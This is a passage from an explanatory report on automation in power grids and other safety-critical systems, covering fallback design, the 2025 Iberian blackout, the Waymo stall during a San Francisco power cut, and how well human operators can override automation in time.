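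The simulations are therefore more about the size of the changes that players can make than about AI. The same slide occurred in the baseline version, where all players were alike and had every option. The result also complicates defining levels by sets of actions. In Hajnorouzi and colleagues' game, extra actions do no harm because the machine follows a strategy that has passed a safety check, but when players sometimes choose badly, each extra action is another mistake they could make.

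Limiting the AI users to small changes prevented the slide. The final score was about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but much worse than the score with a few unrestricted AI users. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range of changes might do better.

This is weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they adapted, and their version has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. The score measures economic welfare, so a low score doesn't mean a blackout. In RAND's plainer account, the operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the AI users' moves, but the simulated players didn't try to understand each other. The working paper suggests the players without AI helped to stabilise the grid.

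The 50 controllers with 60 megawatts each have 3,000 megawatts between them, which is reason enough to limit them as a group even without these simulations. Setting a group limit first requires knowing that all 50 exist. RAND wants regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system, though a useful register would have to include conventional controllers too. With a shared limit of 1,000 megawatts, the system operator could allow each of the 50 controllers 20 megawatts at any time, or let them request larger amounts from a common pool. Fixed shares would leave capacity unused whenever only a few areas were congested. A pool would use it better, but each controller would need a working link to the pool before it could act.

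## What takes over when the automation reaches its limits?

A grid controller that needs permission from a shared pool can't act when its link to the pool fails. An overloaded line keeps heating up in the meantime, so something else has to take over. The three fallbacks that VDE ETG lists for grids (trained staff, a redundant automatic system or a safe operating state) also work for cars, trains and ships.

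A human can deal with problems that nobody planned for, but needs time to notice and understand them. A redundant machine can take over in a fraction of a second, provided that whatever stopped the first doesn't also stop the second. The driverless train in Kuala Lumpur lost its control computer and the backup together. Suppose each of two computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But if 5 per cent of failures hit both computers, perhaps because they share a power supply or a software error, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

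A simpler backup is less likely to share the main controller's faults. In the wind-farm example, a small device at each farm could cut output to a fixed level whenever it lost contact with the controller. It would need no model of the network, though it would often cut output more than necessary.

A safe state is one in which a machine can remain without further decisions, such as being parked off the road for a car. Some machines have no safe state, however good their automation is.

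### Failing safe and failing operational

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going into a state where it can't do harm, usually by stopping. On many trains, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them.

An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. One method is to run three computers and let two outvote the third if it disagrees. If the remaining two later disagree, a vote can't identify the faulty one, and the aircraft needs another way to do so.

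Graceful degradation means losing abilities in steps instead of all at once. An airliner with failed sensors may drop to a simpler control mode, in which the pilot can still steer but the computer no longer prevents a stall. Similarly, in the shipping code's degraded state, a remote operator steers the ship through waves too high for the software.

How these terms apply depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A power station that disconnects itself when the voltage gets too high has failed safe from its owner's point of view, because the equipment survives, but the grid has lost a power station.

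### The handover rules for cars

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver is the first fallback and stopping the car is the second. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a warning to the driver to take over, and must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a halt, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre.

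When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of a motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. The regulation originally limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised this to 130. At 130, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 163 metres to stop. The system therefore has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the motorway ends, and the car stops about 19 seconds later.

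The driver gets those ten seconds only if the automation still works well enough to provide them. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may start immediately. The basic manoeuvre also keeps the car in its lane, so the car can end up stationary on a motorway. Stopping there may well be the best option when the driver is unresponsive, but it relies on the traffic behind being able to stop or go around.

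### When a whole fleet stops

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had cars all over the city. Some stopped where they were and others pulled over, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Local reporters saw Waymo cars blocking intersections and adding to the gridlock. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

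Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Waymo hasn't given figures for the backlog, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly it could grow. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive a minute and no queue forms. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Each request is as easy to answer as before, but the fallback fails because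 it was sized for cars that get into difficulty one at a time.

Stopping can also cause problems when many cars do it at once. Other drivers can go around one car with its hazard lights on, but a hundred stopped cars can block the streets that ambulances and the cars themselves need. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

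During the outage, Waymo told the fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it does so by removing some of the human checks that Waymo added as a precaution in its early deployment. The 7,000 crossings are only modest evidence that the cars can handle dark junctions, because Waymo didn't publish how many attempts ended in a long wait.

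A grid control room could face a similar queue. If 50 congestion controllers hand over to the same operator, a storm that takes all 50 outside their operating domains produces 50 handovers at once.

### Why a grid can't just stop

The San Francisco cars could at least stop without hurting their passengers, but stopping a power grid causes a blackout. A grid with N-1 security can withstand the loss of one line or power station, but only if the others keep running.

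The time available for a fallback depends on what has gone wrong. After a sudden loss of generation, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{\Delta P}{S} \times \frac{f_0}{2H}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost power, $S$ is the total rating of the system and $f_0$ is the normal frequency. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply the system's full rated power. (This is the earlier formula for falling frequency, with the stored energy written as $H$ times $S$.) If a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 5 per cent of its rating, the frequency falls at

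$$0.05 \times \frac{50}{2 \times 4} \approx 0.31 \text{ hertz per second}$$

Without fast reserves, the grid frequency would fall by 1 hertz in about 3.2 seconds, reaching the 49 hertz at which compulsory load shedding starts in Continental Europe. In practice, the fall takes longer or stops before 49 hertz because the reserves begin to respond.

When a grid has less inertia, its frequency falls faster after a loss, which leaves less time to respond. Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, give an inertia estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal just before their 2025 blackout. In an isolated grid with that much inertia, the frequency would fall by 1 hertz in roughly 1.8 to 2.2 seconds after the same 5 per cent loss.

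The ten-second handover for cars would be too slow for a power grid. With the frequency falling at 0.31 hertz per second, ten seconds without a response would take it below 47 hertz, past the last compulsory step of load shedding at 48 hertz. The fallback for a sudden loss of generation therefore has to be another machine that is already running and measuring the frequency itself.

An overloaded line is very different. It warms towards a final temperature $T_{\text{end}}$, quickly at first and then more slowly, and reaches its limit $T_{\max}$ after

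$$t = \tau \ln\frac{T_{\text{end}} - T_0}{T_{\text{end}} - T_{\max}}$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature and $\tau$ describes how slowly the conductor heats. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 minutes, the line starts at 60°C and its limit is 80°C. An overload that would eventually heat it to 100°C takes almost 7 minutes to reach the limit. One that would heat it to 140°C takes about 3. An operator could be a realistic fallback in the milder case, and perhaps in the other one if the remedy is ready.

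### A ladder of grid fallbacks

A grid can't stop, so its fallbacks have to keep as much of it running as possible. The table lists them from least to most disruptive.

| Fallback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last settings | Equipment continues to follow its last orders | The orders go out of date |
| Return to local control | Each device responds to its own measurements | Nothing coordinates the devices |
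| Redispatch conservatively | Operators reduce flows until the grid is secure without the failed automation | Takes minutes and costs money |
| Shed load | Relays or operators disconnect some customers | Harms customers and can raise the voltage |
| Split into islands | The grid separates into parts that run independently | Each part has to balance itself immediately |
| Restart from black | Stations that can start without outside power re-energise the network | Customers wait for hours |

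Holding the last settings is often fine for a few minutes. Suppose the central balancing controller of a large country freezes during the morning, when demand is rising by 100 megawatts a minute. After five minutes the shortage is 500 megawatts. Continental Europe's fast reserves supply about 15 megawatts for each millihertz the frequency falls, so the frequency drops by about 33 millihertz, which is still within the standard range. After half an hour the shortage is 3,000 megawatts, and the fast reserves have nothing left to cover another failure. How long the last settings can be held also depends on the type of order. A wind farm can stay under a maximum-output limit all night, but a 50-megawatt-hour battery with a fixed order to discharge at 50 megawatts is empty in an hour.

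Local control is a natural fallback when the network carrying the central controller's orders fails, because generators can keep correcting frequency and voltage without those orders. But engineers have to set each device beforehand to respond to the quantity that is going wrong.

Conservative redispatch restores the margin that the automation had allowed the system operator to use. In the earlier example, a remedial action scheme let a power station run at 1,500 megawatts when N-1 security would otherwise have held it to 1,000. If the scheme fails, the station must cut its output by 500 megawatts. At 25 megawatts a minute this takes 20 minutes, and if a line is lost during that time, the other could overload with no automatic remedy. A system operator who can't accept this risk needs a second scheme, because redispatch is too slow to remove it.

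VDE ETG describes load shedding as a last resort for voltage problems and overloaded lines as well as for falling frequency, with software dividing the cut among the network areas. Disconnecting customers helps when the voltage is collapsing but makes things worse when it is too high, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up further.

Splitting the grid can protect one part from a disturbance in another, but it rarely leaves supply and demand balanced in both. Suppose the south of a country consumes 5,000 megawatts, produces 4,000 and imports the rest from the north. If the lines between them open, the south suddenly loses 20 per cent of its supply. If the machines running there have a total rating of 5,000 megawatts and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 1.25 hertz per second, dropping from 50 hertz to 49 in 0.8 seconds. The north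 is left with a surplus and must cut generation.

A fast disturbance can skip the first few fallbacks, so giving the operator a list to work through in order isn't enough. Dai and colleagues would expand a system's autonomy only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person to escalate to.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected companies, to investigate. The panel's presentation, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the collapse Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel found several interacting causes and no single root cause.

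In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France followed the agreed procedure and damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. But these steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, although it was still within its limits.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. Their local controls kept this absorption in a fixed ratio to the active power they produced, regardless of the voltage. A plant producing 100 megawatts and absorbing 20 megavars would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was rising. In the minute after 12:32, large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this removed roughly 100 megavars of absorption.

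| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more plants reached their own limits. Each relay was protecting its own equipment. As with the stopped taxis, an action that was reasonable for one machine did harm when many took it, but here each disconnection also raised the voltage at other plants, making them more likely to disconnect.

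Some relays were also set badly. The panel found thresholds below the required levels, and plants that disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times and required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage. The control room's readings were also an incomplete guide to the voltage at the relays. The 400-kilovolt network near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, but overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the other side of a transformer, as Albustami and Taha explain.

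### What the automatic defences did

As the frequency fell, the defence plans disconnected pumps at hydroelectric plants and then blocks of customers. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission system operator, reported that its defences had activated as planned but couldn't contain an incident of this kind. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the panel reached the same one. The evidence is strongest for the transmission network, because Red Eléctrica didn't have enough information to judge the load shedding in distribution networks, and the distribution companies had few detailed recordings.

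The defences failed because they were built for a different problem. Load shedding starts only when the frequency drops, and here it dropped late, after the overvoltage had disconnected about 2,000 megawatts and while it was still spreading. Disconnecting customers and pumps then removed more of the load that was holding the voltage down, so the relays probably added to the overvoltage even though they worked as designed.

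One automatic defence did work. Protective devices opened the lines to France once Iberia and the rest of the European grid were out of step, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits them with stopping the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe. This separation, the island rung of the ladder, saved the larger island, but the smaller one was already short of generation and collapsed within seconds.

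The human fallback was too slow. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, but operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and according to ENTSO-E there was no time to connect the rest. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power continuously, such as suitably controlled generators, could have limited the voltage rise in that time. Thirty-eight seconds is twice as long as the handover and stop at 130 kilometres an hour, but these operators first had to work out which of several hundred possible problems they faced.

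The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically and redesigning defence plans to detect fast voltage changes. It also wants load shedding to avoid disconnecting neighbourhoods that are exporting solar power. Its simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. Albustami and Taha propose a tool to warn of such cascades. For each possible event, it calculates whether the voltage at any relay would pass the relay's setting before the available controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node network, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. The tool needs the same data as the operators did, and they couldn't see most small solar installations.

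### Would more inertia have helped?

Low inertia was an early suspected cause because solar and wind supplied so much of Spain's power that day. The panel, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), tested this and found that even much higher inertia wouldn't have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. Wang and colleagues accept that voltage started the failures but give inertia a larger role in their spread than the panel does. In their simulation, quadrupling inertia slowed the disturbance to 36 per cent of its original speed. Spending $1.7 billion on inertia alone reduced the average frequency deviation over the first two seconds by 9 per cent, while splitting the same sum between inertia and new cross-border lines reduced it by 23 per cent.

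The panel's result is the better guide to this blackout. Wang and colleagues start their simulation with 1,916 megawatts already lost, so it can't show whether inertia would have interrupted the chain of overvoltage trips, and a smaller frequency deviation doesn't mean the grid would have stayed synchronized. Their argument is stronger for failures that begin with a sudden power shortage, where the frequency calculation does determine how much time is available. In Iberia that calculation would have given the wrong deadline, because the problem to control was the voltage, which had been rising for more than a minute before the frequency fell.

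### Restarting

After the collapse, the only remaining fallback was to restart the grid. Engineers restarted some power stations without outside supply and built small isolated grids, called islands, around them, while France and Morocco re-energised the network from its edges. Several islands, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, failed and had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that restoration was delayed because some stations that should have been able to start alone had difficulty doing so, solar and wind plants that nobody could control upset the balance of the islands, and telephone systems failed at distribution companies and power stations. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's transmission network at about 4:00, more than 15 hours after the collapse.

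The panel recommends realistic restart tests at least every three years and 24 hours of backup power for communications that don't depend on public networks. Both recommendations also apply to the higher rungs. A fallback that shares a telephone line, data network or power supply with the automation can fail when it is needed, and the system operator may not find out until then unless somebody has tested the fallback with those shared services switched off.

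## Can human operators override or replace the automation in time?

Control-room operators are a fallback for much of a grid's automation, and the rules for cars, aircraft and AI systems rely on people in similar ways. How well this works depends on what the person has to do. Blocking a single order takes a second or two, but running a network by hand after its controller has failed may take several trained people who understand what went wrong.

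### Five forms of override

The hypothetical controller curtails three wind farms to protect a line. The operator approves a cut if the controller proposes it and waits for an answer, and vetoes it if the controller would otherwise go ahead. The operator can also adjust the controller by changing a setting, such as lowering its maximum cut from 60 megawatts to 30. To stop the controller, the operator switches it off, and to take over, the operator works out the cuts and orders them by hand.

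| Form | Time | Information | Skill | Working control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Enough to check the proposal before the problem gets worse | The proposal, the reasons for it and the alternatives | Judging a plan | A way to send or refuse the order |
| Veto | Less than the controller's waiting time | Notice of the pending action | Spotting a bad plan quickly | A block that takes effect before the action |
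| Adjust | Usually minutes | How the controller will respond to the new setting | Understanding the controller | Access to its targets and limits |
| Stop | Seconds | Signs that the controller is doing harm | Knowing what will happen without it | A switch that works even if the software has crashed |
| Take over | Usually the longest | The state of the whole process | Doing the task by hand | Manual controls and enough people to use them |

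Stopping a controller is quick, but it leaves the operator with the problem the controller was meant to solve. If the operator switches off the wind-farm controller during an overload, the line keeps heating up until somebody orders a cut in the farm's output. A stop button is therefore of limited use unless the operator can also take over.

An override fails if any of the four requirements is missing. In the Iberian blackout, Spain's operators had reactors that could lower the voltage and switches to connect them, but they ran out of time.

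### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case against relying on people as a backup comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has roughly five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can, and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
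2. People lose skills they don't practise, including the fine timing of manual control and their knowledge of how the process behaves.
3. Good decisions depend on an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control in order to get it.
4. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
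5. A takeover usually comes when something is wrong, so it needs more skill than normal operation does.

Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that is possible only for someone already controlling the process. As in Endsley's automation conundrum, the problem gets worse as the automation improves, in this case because operators get less practice. She suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

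The premises aren't equally strong for a power grid. The half-hour limit comes from experiments in which people watched for rare signals, but an operator who is answering calls and planning outages is doing more than watching. Bainbridge also accepts that frequent alarms give operators experience of controlling the process. It is more worrying that operators may lose their skills and up-to-date knowledge of the grid's state, because this can happen even when they are busy. An operator who spends the shift on other work may know very little about the one area that software has been running.

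Bainbridge also argues that nobody can properly check a computer that decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. France's zonal automata, for example, recalculate every 10 seconds, which is 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour shift. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this an impossible task if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. That goes a little too far, since some results are easy to check without repeating the calculation. An operator can see that an overloaded line is back within its limit, but probably wouldn't notice that the software had curtailed 20 megawatts more wind power than it needed to.

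### Does more automation make failures worse?

Like Christopher Wickens, Bainbridge would expect more automation to help while it works but make failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

The analysis ranked both the degrees of automation and the results within each experiment, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means no relationship. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

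| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages support the lumberjack effect, although only half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The damage was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. For that step, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this appears to come from only two experiments, because the others that examined the step didn't measure it. A plausible explanation is that a person who chooses every action has to keep track of the situation, but two experiments are weak support for a design rule.

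Most of the participants in the earlier research were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others, and their measured situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

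Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the failure was in the valve, not the automation. They also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

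The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it suggests that both sets of results could be right because they concern different failures. A grid operator may face a broken transformer while the automation is working, or broken automation while the rest of the grid is working normally. The nuclear experiment is evidence that more automation needn't weaken the response to broken equipment, whereas the laboratory experiments are evidence that it weakens the response when the automation itself fails.

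Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some of the laboratory results in a more realistic study of experts using a complex control simulation at three levels of automation.

### How long does a driver need?

UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers resumed control on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of less than 5. The median rose to about 6 seconds when the drivers were busy with another task.

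People usually respond faster in an emergency, so critical takeovers may be quicker than these times suggest. Even so, the times show why an average is a poor basis for design, since a six-second allowance would have been too short for about half of the distracted drivers.

A driver can also take the wheel quickly without knowing what is in the next lane. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that drivers using either kind of automation had worse situation awareness than manual drivers if they were also doing something else. The evidence is less clear for partial automation, where the driver still has to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting many more glances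 away from the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots are better trained than motorists and practise emergencies, but they can still fail to override an automatic function. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. In response, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors of this kind, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

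The pilots could interrupt MCAS and move the tail back with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. Two cut-out switches stopped it altogether. These also disconnected the tail's electric motor, so the pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the tail.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft, used the cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, which stopped MCAS, but they couldn't trim the aircraft by hand. It was flying very fast, with its engines still near take-off power, and the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently reconnected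 the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's unwanted movement and start to correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, a control column shook to warn of a stall and the crew received conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots had to identify the problem with the tail amid several alarms, some of them false.

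The redesigned MCAS relies less on the pilots' reactions. It compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots also have to train for the failure in a simulator.

### Who should prevail in a conflict?

The 737 MAX pilots were right to resist the automation, but the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner would have survived by following theirs. On 1 July 2002, the Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed their system, so both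 aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was working alone at two workstations, with a telephone system and part of his conflict-warning equipment out of service for maintenance. He didn't know what instructions the crews had received from the automated systems. The rules at the time were also unclear about whether a crew should follow the controller or the automated system when their instructions conflicted. Similarly conflicting instructions had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide the year before.

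International rules now require crews to follow a collision-avoidance command even if a controller contradicts it. This is sensible because the systems on the two aircraft measure the distance between them directly and coordinate opposite manoeuvres, which work reliably only if both crews carry them out. Pilots may still refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft, and a stall or ground-proximity warning takes priority.

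It is therefore better to decide for each function whether the human or the automation should prevail, based on which is likely to have the relevant information and enough time to use it, than to always favour one. On a grid, a protection relay should prevail when a line has a short circuit, because it measures the fault directly and nobody has time to check. But if software then tries to re-energise the line, an operator who knows that a repair crew is working on it should prevail. The system operator has to make these choices in advance, because 43 seconds is too short to decide who has authority.

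### The alarm failure of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the power company FirstEnergy stopped working at 14:14 without warning. The computer running it failed at 14:41. The stalled software then moved to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes after the first. Technicians restarted a computer but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

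Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarms and tended to discount the calls. At about 16:06 another line disconnected, and the failures began to spread uncontrollably. The US-Canadian task force that investigated concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the blackout.

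The operators had almost two hours after the alarms failed, far longer than any driver or pilot in the earlier examples, but they didn't know they had to act. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice if an alarm system wasn't working and suggested putting alarms on alarms. The alarm software could, for example, send a test signal every minute to a separate device that sounds a buzzer if the signal doesn't arrive. The device needs its own power supply and software, because FirstEnergy's backup computer failed along with the original.

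### What Nordic operators expect

Recent research on grid operators is mostly about their expectations. Besides the questionnaire described earlier, Svensson interviewed 18 people who worked on control rooms for transmission, hydropower and nuclear power, nine of whom had been operators. One interviewee from transmission expected operators to struggle most when something goes wrong and they have to step in after a long time in a less active role. The interviewee also said that operators now learn much of the job by making decisions every day, and will need more formal training if a computer makes those decisions.

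Another interviewee expected the decisions to come earlier, when operators choose the input data for the calculations. Operators would then need a different kind of override. If a wrong forecast enters the software in the morning, an operator who notices it at noon may have to correct the data and wait for new results, which takes longer than blocking one order.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, report that Nordic grid operators see automation as essential but worry about its reliability, stress and the skills they will need. The operators are hesitant because they have worked with outdated systems and too many tools. Only 15 people answered the questionnaire, and they appear to be the same 15 as in Svensson's thesis, so the two publications aren't independent evidence. Svensson couldn't establish how many operators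 received the questionnaire. The answers are useful for identifying concerns, but they don't measure how well these operators would take over.

An operator who distrusts the software may catch its mistakes, but may also block a correct action or switch the software off. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

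### When approval becomes a habit

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, says the operator should have the final input when software gives advice. But it warns that operators can get into the habit of pressing "OK" to approve that advice.

A hypothetical example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a tool makes 40 recommendations in a shift and each takes three minutes to check properly, for a total of two hours. If one recommendation in 1,000 is seriously wrong, an operator will find one about every 25 shifts on average, after 50 hours of checking. An operator with other urgent work has a strong incentive to check less carefully, because doing so will almost never let a serious error through.

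Careful checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. An approval step can therefore add work without adding protection. It's most useful when operators have information that the software lacks, such as a call from a repair crew, and when they see few enough recommendations to think about each one.

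### Authority on paper

Operators usually have ample formal authority. NERC's standards require transmission operators to act to keep their areas reliable, and let them give instructions to other companies. Those companies must comply unless an instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Control-room staff may still hesitate to use drastic powers such as disconnecting customers. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they do so under approved guidelines. Without that protection, an operator might wait for certainty until it is too late to act.

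The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the software as well. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to serve as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Article 14 requires a high-risk system's design to let people oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice unexpected performance;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
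- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

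Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, because it also covers their understanding of the system and the risk that they rely on it too much. But it doesn't specify how much time the person must have to intervene, or how often they should succeed. A power grid has to keep running after the AI halts, so the stop button also needs a fallback there.

A system operator that wants effective override for all its automation can't rely on the AI Act alone to define the requirements, because the Act doesn't cover all of that automation. A conventional relay that follows fixed rules acts without anyone's approval, but it isn't an AI system under the Act. An AI forecasting tool may not count as a safety component, even though operators could make a serious mistake by trusting it.

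### Making the human a real safeguard

A required human operator can't be an effective safeguard if responding takes longer than the time available. The available time has to cover noticing the problem, understanding it, choosing a response, and waiting for the equipment to act. In the wind-farm example, a five-minute telephone call would outlast the four-minute veto period, however good the display is. If the line can't tolerate a longer wait, the system operator can add staff or accept that the controller acts alone.

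Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process. Somewhat slower failures may leave time for a few manual actions that operators have practised until they are almost automatic. Automation then has to handle whatever the operators can't finish in time.

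Automation should also make its own failures obvious. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until the correction runs out. Suppose a large power station slowly loses 400 megawatts of output over an hour. Automatic balancing raises output elsewhere and the frequency stays normal, so the control room may not notice that only 100 of its 500 megawatts of reserve are left. An alarm on the reserve as well as the frequency would give operators most of that hour to act. For the same reason, graceful degradation helps only if the operator knows which abilities the system has lost.

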